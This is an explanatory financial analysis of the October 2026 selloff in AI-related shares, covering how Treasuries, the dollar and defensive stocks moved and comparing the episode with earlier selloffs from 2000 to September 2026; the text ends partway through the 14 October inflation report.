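# Treasuries, the dollar and defensive stocks in the October 2026 AI selloff: a preview of an AI bust?

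## How bonds, the dollar and defensive stocks usually behave when shares fall

In mid-October 2026 the shares and bonds of companies that depend on heavy spending on artificial intelligence (AI) fell sharply. Traders call this group the AI trade, which includes chipmakers, data-center operators and their power suppliers. Reuters' *U.S. dollar heads for weekly fall as investors gauge AI selloff impact* (2026) reported that analysts thought Wednesday 14 October might have been "a preview" of what a much larger fall in AI shares would do to the dollar and other currencies. Thierry Wizman, a strategist at Macquarie Group, said in the same report that the day had shown that a poorer outlook for AI investment could bring down both the dollar and US bond yields. On this view, an AI bust would be a lasting cut in AI capex (capital expenditure, mainly on chips, data centers and power supply), along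 with a fall in the prices that depend on it.

US Treasuries, which are federal government bonds, rose in price even though inflation was higher than expected. The dollar fell over the week, although it had usually risen in earlier market scares. Shares in some large companies outside technology rose, including the oil producer Exxon Mobil, the drugmaker Eli Lilly and the retailer Walmart.

To judge whether the October 2026 selloff was a preview of an AI bust, we need to know how Treasuries, the dollar and defensive stocks usually behave when shares fall. The common view that investors buy safe havens, assets that tend to rise when riskier ones fall, is roughly right for some periods and wrong for others.

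### Price, yield and duration

A Treasury pays fixed sums on fixed dates, but its price changes from day to day. The yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price. A buyer who pays more for the same payments earns a lower return, so yields fall when Treasuries rally and rise when they sell off.

How far the price moves depends mostly on how long the buyer has to wait for the money. The standard measure is modified duration:

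percentage change in price ≈ −(modified duration) × (change in yield, in percentage points)

A 10-year Treasury that yields 5.2% and sells at par, its face value of 100, pays 2.60 every six months and returns the 100 at the end. For a bond at par, modified duration is (1 − 1.026⁻²⁰) / 0.052, or about 7.7, where 1.026 reflects half a year's interest and 20 is the number of half-years. If the yield falls by 14 basis points (0.14 percentage points), the price rises by 7.7 × 0.14, or about 1.1%. Valuing each payment separately at the new yield gives a price of 101.09, so the duration estimate is close for small moves.

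The 10-year Treasury yield did fall by about 14 basis points, from near 5.24% at the end of Friday 9 October (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks end mixed as tech shares slide*, 2026) to 5.10% the following Thursday (Yardeni, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, 2026). At yields like these, a 2-year Treasury has a duration of roughly 1.9 and a 30-year bond has a duration of roughly 14.5, so the same fall in yield would raise the price of the 2-year by about 0.3% and the price of the 30-year by about 2%.

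These moves are small compared with a chip stock's, but they matter to large funds. Many pension and retirement portfolios hold 60% shares and 40% bonds. If shares lose 2% on a day when bonds gain 1.1%, the portfolio loses about 0.8%; without the bond gain it would lose 1.2%. This works only if bonds rise when shares fall, and by August 2026 some people doubted that they would. *Wall Street's bulls are starting to admit the earnings bubble is real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, as saying that "the 60/40 portfolio is broken".

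### Two ways to take a yield apart

An investor who wants to lend for ten years can buy one long bond or a string of short ones. The yield on the long bond should therefore equal the short-term interest rate that investors expect on average over the ten years, plus whatever extra they ask for tying up their money. That extra is the term premium:

yield = expected average short-term rate + term premium

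If investors expect short-term rates to average 4.5% and the 10-year yield is 5.2%, the remaining 0.7 points are the term premium. Nobody can observe either part directly, and estimates depend on the model. The short-term rate depends mainly on the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. The term premium depends on how many bonds the government and companies sell, how uncertain inflation is, and how useful bonds are as insurance against a fall in shares. Pflueger (2026), in *When Bonds Move with Stocks*, attributes about half of the fall in 10-year yields since the 1980s to bonds becoming better insurance.

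The same yield also divides another way:

yield = real yield + expected inflation

The real yield is the return after inflation. Investors can measure it from the yields on Treasury bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. The gap between an ordinary bond's yield and an inflation-indexed bond's yield is a slightly imperfect measure of expected inflation, because it also includes compensation for inflation risk. The two divisions split the same yield, so their parts overlap. When investors expect the Fed to raise rates faster than inflation, both the expected short-term rate and the real yield go up.

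### Growth shocks and inflation shocks

A growth shock is news that lowers expected economic growth. Shares fall because investors expect smaller profits. Investors also expect the Fed to cut rates, which lowers the first term of the first equation, and weaker demand to slow inflation, which lowers the second term of the second equation. Yields fall and bond prices rise, so gains on Treasuries offset part of the loss on shares for investors who hold both.

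An inflation shock is news that raises expected inflation, such as a jump in the price of oil. Bond prices fall because their fixed payments will buy less and the Fed may raise rates. Shares often fall too, because higher yields make distant profits worth less today and higher rates slow the economy. When both fall, bonds add to an investor's losses.

*Bond-Stock Comovements* (Campbell, Pflueger and Viceira, 2026) traces over fifty years when bonds fell with shares and when they rose as shares fell. It uses the bond-stock beta, calculated by regressing the daily return on a 10-year government bond on the daily return on shares. With a beta of 0.2, bonds lose 0.2% on average on a day when shares lose 1%; with a beta of −0.2, they gain 0.2%. The beta always has the same sign as the correlation between the two returns. In the United States it was positive from the 1970s to the late 1990s, turned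 negative around 2000, and stayed negative for two decades. Most people who now call Treasuries a safe haven gained their working experience in this second period, which includes the 2008 crisis, when shares collapsed and Treasuries rallied. The beta rose above zero again in 2023–25, but Campbell, Pflueger and Viceira think it is too early to say whether the pattern from before 2000 is back.

(Some market reports give the correlation between shares and yields instead. As MSCI, the index company, points out, it has the opposite sign, because bond prices rise as yields fall.)

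Whether an inflation shock makes bonds a bad hedge depends on the central bank. If oil prices jump and the Fed raises rates hard, a recession follows, and shares and bonds fall together. If the Fed holds its rate instead, the real short-term rate falls, which supports the economy and share prices, while expected inflation still hurts long bonds. Bonds and shares then move in opposite directions. Campbell and his colleagues therefore argue that the positive bond betas of the 1980s required both volatile supply shocks and a central bank that put inflation ahead of employment. In 2021 and 2022, they say, the beta stayed negative despite the highest inflation in four decades because investors at first expected a mild response from the Fed.

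In their account, when investors become more averse to risk without any news about growth or inflation, Treasuries gain only if people already regard them as safe. In a period when recessions come with high inflation, frightened investors sell long bonds along with shares and move into short-term assets. "Flight to safety" is therefore not a separate force that always lifts 10-year bonds.

By these tests, October 2026 was an unpromising month for Treasuries. Consumer prices in September were 3.7% higher than a year earlier, according to a Chinese market report, 金融界's *AI泡沫担忧引发资金回流，美债正在重新找回“避险资产”角色* (2026). Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, cost more than $106 a barrel, and the Fed looked more likely to raise its rate next than to cut it. In May, the Harris School of Public Policy's *Why Stocks and Bonds Are Moving Together Again* (2026) had already classed that year's oil shock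 as one of the supply disruptions that can push down shares and bonds together.

The fall in shares on 14 October could reflect either an inflation shock or weaker growth expectations. Share prices alone can't distinguish between the two, which is why the bond market gets so much attention in this episode. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributed the fall to accelerating inflation, which led investors to expect higher rates and could slow the construction of AI data centers by making borrowing more expensive. But an inflation shock should have left yields higher. Yardeni notes that yields retreated from their highs that Wednesday and fell again on Thursday, and he infers that investors had lowered their expectations of growth.

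### The dollar and its "smile"

The dollar tends to rise in a panic for fairly mechanical reasons. Companies and banks around the world owe debts in dollars, and when lenders stop renewing those debts, the borrowers must find dollars to repay them. Foreigners who want the safety of Treasuries have to buy dollars first. American investors sell holdings abroad and bring the money home. The dollar can rise even when the trouble starts in the United States, as it did steeply in the autumn of 2008, during a crisis that had begun in American mortgages.

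The dollar also tends to rise in good times if the United States is growing faster than other countries. Fast growth raises interest rates and expected profits, and both attract foreign money. The economist Stephen Jen, who worked at Morgan Stanley in the early 2000s, combined the two observations in what he called the dollar smile. On a graph of the dollar's value against the state of the US economy, the dollar is high at the left, during a global panic, and at the right, when the United States outgrows other countries. It is lower in the middle, when US growth is mediocre and investors elsewhere are calm enough to keep their money at home.

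Before the selloff the dollar was on the right of this curve. Reuters' *Euro gets much-needed reprieve as AI wobbles rock the dollar* (2026) describes it as "propelled in part by the AI boom". If bad news about AI merely leads investors to expect slower American growth and lower American interest rates, the dollar falls to the middle of the curve. It would rise up the left side if the news caused a panic that spread to lenders everywhere. The curve doesn't show how bad the news would have to be to cause a rise rather than a fall, so a fall in the dollar during a modest selloff is weak evidence of how it would behave in a severe one.

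The usual yardstick is the dollar index, which measures the dollar against six currencies. ICE (2021), the exchange group that publishes it, gives the weights:

| Currency | Weight |
|---|---|
| Euro | 57.6% |
| Japanese yen | 13.6% |
| British pound | 11.9% |
| Canadian dollar | 9.1% |
| Swedish krona | 4.2% |
| Swiss franc | 3.6% |

The weights have not changed since 1973, and they leave out the currencies of China, South Korea and Taiwan, three countries at the center of the electronics trade. Because the index is a weighted geometric average, a 1% fall of the dollar against the euro alone lowers it by almost 0.6%, while a 1% fall against the Swiss franc, a favorite refuge in October, lowers it by less than 0.04%. So news about Europe can move the index a lot. In the five weeks before the selloff, the euro lost more than 3% on worries about French debt and winter energy supplies. That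 alone adds roughly 1.7% to the index, a rise that had little to do with the United States.

The dollar index fell over the week as a whole, but it rose on Wednesday 14 October, the day analysts had singled out as a preview of an AI bust. Reuters reports that it rose because the inflation data outweighed the fall in technology shares.

### Defensive stocks

A defensive stock is a share in a company whose sales depend little on the business cycle. Households buy about as much food, medicine and electricity in a recession as in a boom, so profits at food retailers, drugmakers and power utilities fall less than profits at chipmakers or carmakers. That gives investors less reason to sell the shares. A stock that typically moves 0.6% for each 1% move in the market would fall about 6% if the market fell 10%.

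Defensive stocks that fall less than the market still lose money. They can rise while the market falls if fund managers who must stay invested in shares sell other sectors to buy them, which traders call rotation. Lower bond yields also help, since a steady dividend is worth more when Treasuries pay less. Thursday 22 October was a clear example. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026) reported that technology shares in the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, lost 3%, while consumer staples (food, drink and household goods) gained 3.11% and utilities 1.98%. Treasury yields fell sharply the same day.

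Not every stock that rises in a selloff is defensive. Baystreet.ca's *Why Investors Fled to Eli Lilly, Walmart, and Energy* describes all of October's winners as safer, low-growth and dividend-paying. That description fits Walmart but fits Exxon poorly, because Exxon's profits follow the oil price, and a growth shock usually lowers oil prices along with shares.

### How AI capex came to depend on lenders

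In the first years of the boom, the largest cloud companies paid for AI capex mostly out of their own profits. As their budgets outgrew those profits, they began to sell bonds on a large scale. Neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI computing power, had relied on borrowing from early on to buy their chips. Lichtenberg reports that by late May 2026 Slok was naming bond sales by the big cloud companies as a source of pressure on medium-term yields.

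So the build-out came to depend on the credit spread, which is the yield on a company's bond minus the yield on a Treasury of similar maturity. When lenders grow doubtful, the spread widens, and new data centers cost more to finance even if Treasury yields are falling. On 12 October Hock Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Broadcom, warned that a shortage of capital could become a bigger obstacle than shortages of chips, memory or electricity. Within three days CoreWeave's bonds had dropped below 80 cents on the dollar.

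## Earlier selloffs and forecasts of an AI bust, from 2000 to September 2026

Technology shares fell hard several times before October 2026, and Treasuries, the dollar and defensive stocks did not respond the same way each time. Their responses depended mostly on what set off the fall.

| Episode | Main trigger | Shares | 10-year yield | Dollar index | Defensive or broader stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
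| March 2000 to October 2002 | Growth | Nasdaq −78% | 6.4% to 3.6% | Rose until mid-2001, fell in 2002 | Consumer staples rose |
| 27 January 2025 | Growth, within AI | Nasdaq −3.1% | −9 basis points | Slightly lower | Consumer staples almost +3% |
| 2 to 11 April 2025 | Policy | S&P 500 −12% by 8 April | 4.2% to 4.5%, after a dip below 4% | About −3.5% | All sectors fell on 4 April |
| 15 May 2026 | Inflation | Nasdaq −1.5% | +14 basis points | +0.3% | Dow −1.1% |
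| July 2026 | Growth, within AI, then inflation and policy | Chip index −21% | About 4.4% to 4.7% | Near 101 in mid-July, weaker on 29 July | Rose on 28 July, no shelter on 29 July |
| 14 September 2026 | Possible limits on AI development, plus inflation | Chip index −5.9% | Touched 5% | — | Dow −0.3% |

The chip index is the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chipmakers. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, is only a rough measure of defensive stocks because it includes some technology companies.

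### The dot-com bust

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite peaked on 10 March 2000 and had lost 78% by 9 October 2002. During the boom, companies had laid more fiber-optic cable and bought more computers than their customers could use. When the orders stopped, business investment fell, and a recession began in March 2001. The Fed cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% in 2001. Between the Nasdaq's peak and its low, the 10-year Treasury yield fell from about 6.4% to about 3.6%, so investors who held Treasuries alongside technology shares had a large gain to set against their losses.

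Of the earlier selloffs, the dot-com bust was the closest in cause to an AI bust, because the end of a boom in capital spending weakened the economy. Treasuries rose, as they usually do in a growth shock. But the Fed could cut rates quickly then because inflation was modest and falling, and in 2000 Washington was running a budget surplus and buying back some of its own bonds. By August 2026, Torsten Slok of Apollo was warning of projected government debt of 175% of GDP. Lichtenberg reports that Slok had earlier blamed the rise in long-term yields on "more Treasury supply and less Fed demand". A similar fall in investment would therefore occur in a much less favorable bond market.

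The dollar took nearly two years to weaken after the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000. The dollar index rose from about 105 at the Nasdaq's peak to about 121 by July 2001. It fell decisively only in 2002, ending that year at about 102. Europe and Japan were slowing too, so foreign investors had few better places to put their money. An investor who sold dollars in March 2000, correctly believing that the American technology boom was over, would have lost money for a long time.

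Consumer staples ended the bear market higher than they began it, partly because they started cheap. Investors had neglected them during the boom, and Procter & Gamble had lost about 30% in a single day in March 2000 after a profit warning. Utilities rose strongly in 2000 but collapsed over the next two years, when the energy trader Enron failed and other power companies turned out to have borrowed too much. Their collapse matters for 2026 because some power suppliers are now part of the AI trade.

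### Two shocks in 2025

On 27 January 2025 investors reacted to a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that performed nearly as well as the best American models and had apparently cost far less to train. They worried that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good AI needed fewer of them. Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing its market value by about $590 billion, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. The Nasdaq fell 3.1%. Vistra, a power producer that investors had bought as a supplier to data centers, fell 28%.

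The 10-year yield fell from about 4.62% to 4.53%, consumer staples gained almost 3%, and the dollar slipped slightly while the yen and the Swiss franc rose. The yield, staples and the dollar moved in the same directions during the selloff week in October 2026. Conditions were easier for bonds in the earlier selloff, however. The Fed had cut its rate three times between September and December 2024, by a total of one percentage point, and investors expected more cuts, so weaker growth led directly to lower yields.

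Nvidia regained about half of its loss the next day, so the episode gives no evidence about a fall that lasts.

The second shock was President Trump's announcement on 2 April 2025 of tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The S&P 500 lost 12% in four trading days. For the first two of those days Treasuries worked as a safe haven, and the 10-year yield dipped below 4%, but by 11 April it had risen to nearly 4.5%. The dollar index lost about 3.5% between 2 and 11 April. Consumer staples edged up on 3 April, but on 4 April every sector of the S&P 500 fell.

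Tariffs both raise import prices and weaken growth, so an inflation shock could explain the rise in yields. It can't easily explain why the dollar didn't gain, as it normally does when American yields rise. Two other explanations fit better. Foreign investors may have wanted fewer American assets of any kind, and hedge funds that had bought Treasuries with borrowed money had to sell them when lenders asked for more collateral. Either way, a policy decision triggered the selloff and removed the protection that Treasuries and the dollar usually give.

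### May 2026: rising yields hit AI shares

The May 2026 selloff began in the bond market. High inflation readings for April came out early in the week of 11 May, and the war with Iran was holding up oil shipments. On Friday 15 May Brent crude rose to $109.26 a barrel. Carew and Kiderlin (2026), in *Global shares stumble while bond yields climb on inflation worries*, report that the S&P 500 fell 1.24% and the Nasdaq 1.54%, a day after AI-related shares had lifted both to record closes. The 10-year yield jumped 13.8 basis points to 4.597%. Traders put the chance of a Fed rate rise by year-end at roughly 39%, up from less than 14% a week earlier.

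A 10-year Treasury has a modified duration of about 7.9 at that yield, so its price fell about 1.1%. A portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds would have lost nearly 1.2%, almost as much as shares alone. Gold also fell by more than 2%. But the dollar index rose 0.33% to 99.28, its fifth daily gain in a row, because investors expected higher American interest rates.

This was an ordinary inflation shock, and its trigger explains the bond and currency moves. Yields rose and shares fell, as in April 2025, but the dollar's direction distinguishes the two selloffs. It rose this time, when investors expected the Fed to act against inflation, and fell in April 2025, when they doubted American assets more generally.

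Good economic news could also hurt stocks. On 5 June a strong jobs report revived fears of a rate rise, and technology shares led the worst selloff since the previous October. Lichtenberg (2026) names weak guidance from Broadcom as a second cause in *"Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999"*.

### July 2026: the chip crash

The chip index reached a record on 22 June and then lost 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008. Fortune's *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* (2026) puts the loss in market value at $2.2 trillion. Investors had begun to doubt that the largest technology companies could keep raising their capital spending on AI, and cheaper open models suggested that AI might need less computing power. Forced selling added to the fall. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund led by Leopold Aschenbrenner, had to sell billions of dollars of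 technology shares to meet its lenders' demands for cash. Investors also had large gains to cash in. ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026) noted on 17 July that the memory maker Micron was still up 209% for the year.

Treasury yields rose in July, although doubts about AI demand are a growth shock, at least for one industry, and on their own should have lowered them. The U.S. Treasury listed the 10-year yield at 4.44% around the end of June, and 每日经济新闻's *美股AI硬件个股快速走弱 费城半导体指数回吐5%涨幅而转跌* (2026) linked to a report of 4.74% on 31 July. A rise of 30 basis points takes about 2.4% off the price of a 10-year bond, so over the month as a whole Treasuries gave holders of chip shares no protection.

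Single days looked better. On Thursday 16 July the Nasdaq fell 1.5%, yet nearly three in four stocks in the S&P 500 rose, according to AsiaOne's *Slumping AI stocks drag down markets around the world* (2026). The healthcare company Abbott gained 10.7% after raising its profit forecast. The 10-year Treasury yield barely moved, at 4.56%, compared with 3.97% before the war with Iran began.

The next day the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) that performed nearly as well as Anthropic's best. The chip index closed 20% below its record. AsiaOne's *World stocks fall in semiconductor rout; oil rises on Middle East escalation* (2026) quotes Mona Mahajan, head of investment strategy at Edward Jones, who noted demand for government bonds. That demand was slight, as the 10-year yield fell 1.55 basis points, equivalent to a price rise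 of about 0.1%, while the S&P 500 lost 1%. Energy was the only sector to gain, rising 1.16% according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026). Utilities fell, but by less than the faster-growing industries. Yields and the dollar both fell over the week, but the drop in chip shares may not have been the reason, because tame inflation data had already led traders to expect fewer rate rises. On Monday 20 July the 10-year yield rose back 6 basis points to 4.60% and the dollar index rose to 100.95, according to Briefing.com's *Bond Market Update* (2026).

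The clearest rotation came on 28 July. South Korea's Kospi index, which two memory-chip makers dominate, fell 10.8%, and Micron lost 8.9% in New York. The S&P 500 still rose 0.2%, and Coca-Cola gained 5% on good results. Newsquawk's *Stocks mixed amid AI rout as oil plummets on US-Iran optimism* (2026) lists health care and consumer staples among the best sectors, with Treasuries up and the dollar flat or lower. All three assets moved as they later would in October. But *Wall Street's flip from AI to less-loved stocks accelerates* (Choe, 2026) attributes the fall in the 10-year yield, from 4.65% to 4.60%, to a 4.4% drop in oil prices and a weak consumer survey. Hopes for peace in the Gulf, which pushed oil down, therefore explain at least part of the rise in Treasuries.

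A day later, on 29 July, the Dow lost 2.2%, its worst day since April 2025, according to n-tv's *Dow Jones fällt so stark wie zuletzt im April 2025* (2026). CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, described a deeper selloff in AI shares, this time with no offsetting move into other sectors. President Trump had threatened to hit Iran hard after a missile attack on American forces in Jordan, and oil surged. The Fed had left its rate unchanged, and its new chair, Kevin Warsh, had declined to say what he would do next.

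On 29 July, short-term yields fell while long-term yields rose, and the dollar weakened against most major currencies. If investors had simply expected the Fed to raise rates soon, short-term yields should have risen. CME Group's explanation is that some investors had concluded Warsh would talk about inflation without acting on it. That would raise the term premium and the inflation investors expect over ten years, and make the dollar less attractive. On this account, the moves resembled those of April 2025 on a smaller scale, but were caused by doubts about the Fed's credibility rather than by tariffs.

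Money that left chipmakers during these weeks mostly stayed in shares. Goldman Sachs strategists found that the equal-weighted S&P 500, in which the smallest company counts as much as Nvidia, had outperformed the ordinary index by more than 7.3% for the first time since 2009. Microsoft's shares rose 17% in a day at the end of July after it reported results, so investors were still willing to back AI spending that produced revenue.

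### 14 September 2026: sellers and buyers of chips part ways

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger safety measures and slower AI development after demonstrations of what new models could do in cyberattacks. Sam Altman of OpenAI and others backed him. When markets opened on Monday, chipmakers and neoclouds fell. But *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Alphabet rose almost 2% in morning trading, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta roughly 1.4%.

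Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the split to her. Nvidia's revenue comes from its customers' capital spending. If AI progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop adding data centers and keep earning money from the ones they had, so their cash flow would rise. Amazon had done something similar after the pandemic, when it cut back on building warehouses. Luria doubted a slowdown was coming because no laboratory had announced a halt to training. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought that rivals would use any pause to catch up and that China would not pause.

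By the close the chip index had lost 5.86% and the S&P 500 only 0.48%, according to the Korean outlet inews24's *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (2026). The possibility of an AI slowdown explains that gap but not the move in Treasuries, where oil and the Fed outweighed any effect of the AI news on expected growth. The 10-year yield passed 5% during the day, its highest since October 2023, before easing to 4.987%. Saudi Arabia had shut a major pipeline that bypasses the Strait of Hormuz, Brent closed at $105.68, and futures prices implied a 92% chance that the Fed would raise its rate that week. According to trend.at's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026), shares recovered some ground as oil came off its highs.

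Luria's argument implies that if the big cloud companies built less, they would sell fewer bonds, which would ease the pressure Slok saw on medium-term yields. This effect could not be seen in the day's prices, and it applies to a bust in which those companies choose to stop building. If lenders instead refused to finance weaker borrowers, the bust would hurt neoclouds first and could spread to other corporate bonds.

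### What forecasters had said a bust would do

The best-known estimate of the wealth at risk came from Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In *The Economist* in October 2025, she calculated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households more than $20 trillion, about 70% of annual US output, and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. Chip shares lost $2.2 trillion in July 2026, about 6% of the combined loss she estimated.

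She expected the loss to cut American consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about 2 points, before counting any fall in investment. Americans spend roughly $20 trillion a year, so a 3.5% cut is $0.7 trillion, or about 3.5 cents for each dollar of lost wealth, which is within the usual range of estimates. The figure depends heavily on the assumption that prices stay down, since people who expect a quick recovery have less reason to cut their spending.

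Gopinath also doubted that a rising dollar would soften foreigners' losses on American shares, as it had in past crises. She pointed out that the dollar had fallen against most major currencies in 2025, although many economists had expected tariffs and government borrowing to lift it.

The IMF's own scenario was much milder than Gopinath's, mostly because it assumed a smaller fall in share prices. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate correction in AI share prices, together with tighter financial conditions, would lower global growth by about 0.4 percentage points from a forecast of 3.3%. The Bank of England was more concerned with who would bear the losses. Its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited projections that AI infrastructure spending would exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the largest technology companies' own cash flow,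 mostly as debt.

A loss of output alone does not determine interest rates. Weaker spending gives a central bank reason to cut rates, but in the autumn of 2026 high oil prices gave the Fed a reason to wait. Slok considered the 60/40 portfolio broken and thought the real danger was a reversal of the AI trade or greater worry about government deficits. His view and the dot-com precedent suggest opposite outcomes for Treasuries.

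Other forecasts focused on profits. Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs thought technology shares might be reasonably priced relative to their earnings while the earnings themselves were a bubble. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, had calculated that since 1985 analysts had predicted annual earnings growth of about 13% for S&P 500 companies, but actual growth was roughly 7%. If Oppenheimer and Lamont were right, a bust would come through disappointing results, probably over several quarters.

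### Expectations on 1 October 2026

At the start of October, an informed investor would have trusted defensive stocks most. They had gained in January 2025 and on 28 July 2026, when the bad news was almost entirely about AI. When investors had wider reasons to sell, defensive stocks failed, as on 4 April 2025, or the rotation out of AI shares stopped, as on 29 July 2026. Energy shares also looked useful because they had rallied on 23 September, when oil rose almost 4% and the rest of the market fell, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends down as oil prices, Treasury yields rise* (2026).

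There was little evidence about how the dollar would move. It had stayed flat or fallen slightly during AI scares, and had risen on expectations of higher American interest rates. A modest fall would have surprised few people if AI news dominated, and a rise would have been the natural guess if inflation did.

Treasuries were the hardest to predict, and most of the recent evidence was against them. Yields had risen through the July crash and reached 5% on the day of the September scare. Strong business data on 23 September had pushed them up again and strengthened bets on a rate rise in October. The case for Treasuries was that their prices already reflected so much bad news. Because investors expected rate rises, yields could fall without a Fed cut if investors decided that the Fed would raise rates less than they had expected. For that to happen, the news about AI had to be bad enough to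 outweigh the news about inflation, and in 2026 it had not yet clearly done so. A high inflation reading in the same week as an AI selloff would have led most investors to expect higher yields.

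## The selloff of 7 to 16 October 2026, day by day

Shares began to fall on 7 October, the day after the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both closed at records. On Wednesday 14 October, the consumer price report for September showed more inflation than economists had expected. The Nasdaq lost 4.5% that week.

| Date | S&P 500 close | Nasdaq close | 10-year yield, end of day | Dollar index, end of day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
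| Tue 6 Oct | 7,818.93 | 27,599.79 | — | 101.83 |
| Wed 7 Oct | 7,801.77 (−0.22%) | 27,538.69 (−0.22%) | about 5.29% | — |
| Thu 8 Oct | 7,765.36 (−0.47%) | 27,193.34 (−1.25%) | 5.227% | about 102.13 |
| Fri 9 Oct | 7,811.54 (+0.59%) | 27,366.17 (+0.64%) | about 5.24% | 102.22 |
| Mon 12 Oct | 7,807.24 (−0.06%) | 27,245.90 (−0.44%) | Market closed | about 102.59 |
| Tue 13 Oct | 7,805.45 (−0.02%) | 27,204.38 (−0.15%) | about 5.22% | 102.18 |
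| Wed 14 Oct | 7,718.94 (−1.11%) | 26,692.87 (−1.88%) | about 5.20% | 102.55 |
| Thu 15 Oct | 7,744.06 (+0.33%) | 26,713.02 (+0.08%) | about 5.10% | about 102.0 |
| Fri 16 Oct | 7,659.44 (−1.09%) | 26,140.03 (−2.14%) | — | about 101.84 |

The share prices are official closes. Bonds and currencies trade almost around the clock, and each news agency takes its closing figure at its own time late in the day, so small differences between agencies are not meaningful. For example, Reuters' figures for 15 October imply that the dollar index closed at about 102.45 on 14 October, a tenth of a point lower than in the table.

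### A 24-year high in yields, then news about OpenAI

Treasury yields rose more between July and September than in any quarter since 1994, according to 金融界. On Monday 5 October the 10-year yield settled at 5.31%, its highest close since April 2002, but shares still rose (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher despite surging Treasury yields*, 2026). The next day Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, said that demand for computing was still growing faster than supply, and both indexes set their last records before the selloff (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum*, 2026). The dollar index ended that Tuesday at 101.833, according to 每日经济新闻's *美元指数6日下跌* (2026).

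The 10-year yield peaked at 5.368% during trading on Wednesday 7 October, then fell to about 5.29% by the end of the day after a Treasury auction drew strong demand. The 5.37% that most accounts quote is an intraday figure, and Monday's 5.31% remained the highest close. The small fall in shares that day had several causes besides AI. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Treasury yields touch multi-year highs* (2026) reported that industrial companies lost the most, with Caterpillar down 5.75% after two US agencies opened an inquiry into the market for farm equipment.

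On Thursday 8 October the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion lower than expected. Annualized revenue usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so the shortfall was roughly $1.7 billion a month. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as oil price surges* (2026) measures the shortfall against earlier market projections, but 樊's *纳指、标普两连阴，OpenAI利空令芯片股重挫* (2026) measures it against OpenAI's own earlier guidance. Missing its own guidance would be worse news, since a company knows its order book better than outsiders do.

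On the same day, news broke that Broadcom was arranging $50 billion of financing for OpenAI and that Oracle was also looking for money. According to 樊, investors worried that borrowing on this scale would leave technology companies competing for the same capital. Oracle fell 5.5%, Broadcom 4.4% and the chip index more than 3.3%. Memory-chip makers Micron, SanDisk and South Korea's SK Hynix each fell more than 4%, even though Samsung Electronics had forecast a record quarterly profit.

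Treasury yields fell too. The 10-year yield slid from its morning high and closed 5 basis points lower at 5.227%. Oil rose 4% the same day, and new claims for unemployment benefits dropped to 197,000. An auction of 30-year bonds met steady demand.

Most investors had stopped worrying about the OpenAI report by Friday 9 October. The S&P 500 recovered all of Thursday's loss and closed within 0.1% of its record, and the 10-year yield edged back up to 5.24%. The chip index, however, fell again.

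### Oil, Iran and a warning about capital

Oil prices rose throughout these days. Brent crude settled at $100.20 a barrel on 7 October, $104.28 on 8 October and $106.65 on 12 October, a rise of more than 6% in three trading days. The Group of Seven had just agreed to release 100 million barrels of crude and diesel from emergency reserves, but the agreement had lowered prices only briefly.

The main worry was oil supply from the Middle East. On 8 October President Trump wrote that talks with Iran were productive and that the United States would not attack before the midterm elections on 3 November, although its blockade would continue. Oil lost part of that day's gain after the post. Over the weekend he announced an "energy ceasefire" between Russia and Ukraine, but oil still rose on Monday. By Wednesday 14 October ABC News had reported a statement by Iran's Revolutionary Guards that a ship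 had sunk after hitting a mine in the Strait of Hormuz.

On Monday 12 October, Hock Tan of Broadcom warned about a shortage of capital at a conference in Singapore and compared many AI investors to gamblers in a casino. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, shared his concern about financing. The chip index lost about 2.6%, its fourth fall in a row, Xinhua reported. But eight of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose and Meta gained more than 3%, so the index barely moved. The Treasury market was closed for Columbus Day, so cash bond prices could not react to the warning that day.

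On Tuesday, Micron, SK Hynix and the equipment maker Applied Materials led another fall in chip shares, and the S&P 500 lost less than two points, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end lower amid chip selloff* (2026). The 10-year yield eased to around 5.22%. The hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones said he would bet against American shares throughout 2027 because the market reminded him of the months before the dot-com bust. The dollar index fell 0.4% to 102.180, according to 东方财富网's *美元指数13日下跌* (2026), a day before the inflation report and the slump in CoreWeave.

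### 14 October: the consumer price report

Consumer prices rose 0.6% in September, the largest monthly increase in five months, which took the annual rate to 3.7%. Core prices, which exclude food and energy, rose 0.3%, also more than economists had expected. If each pace lasted a year, overall prices would rise by 7.4% and core prices by 3.7%. Food and energy together rose much faster than everything else, but core inflation was also running well above the Fed's 2% target.

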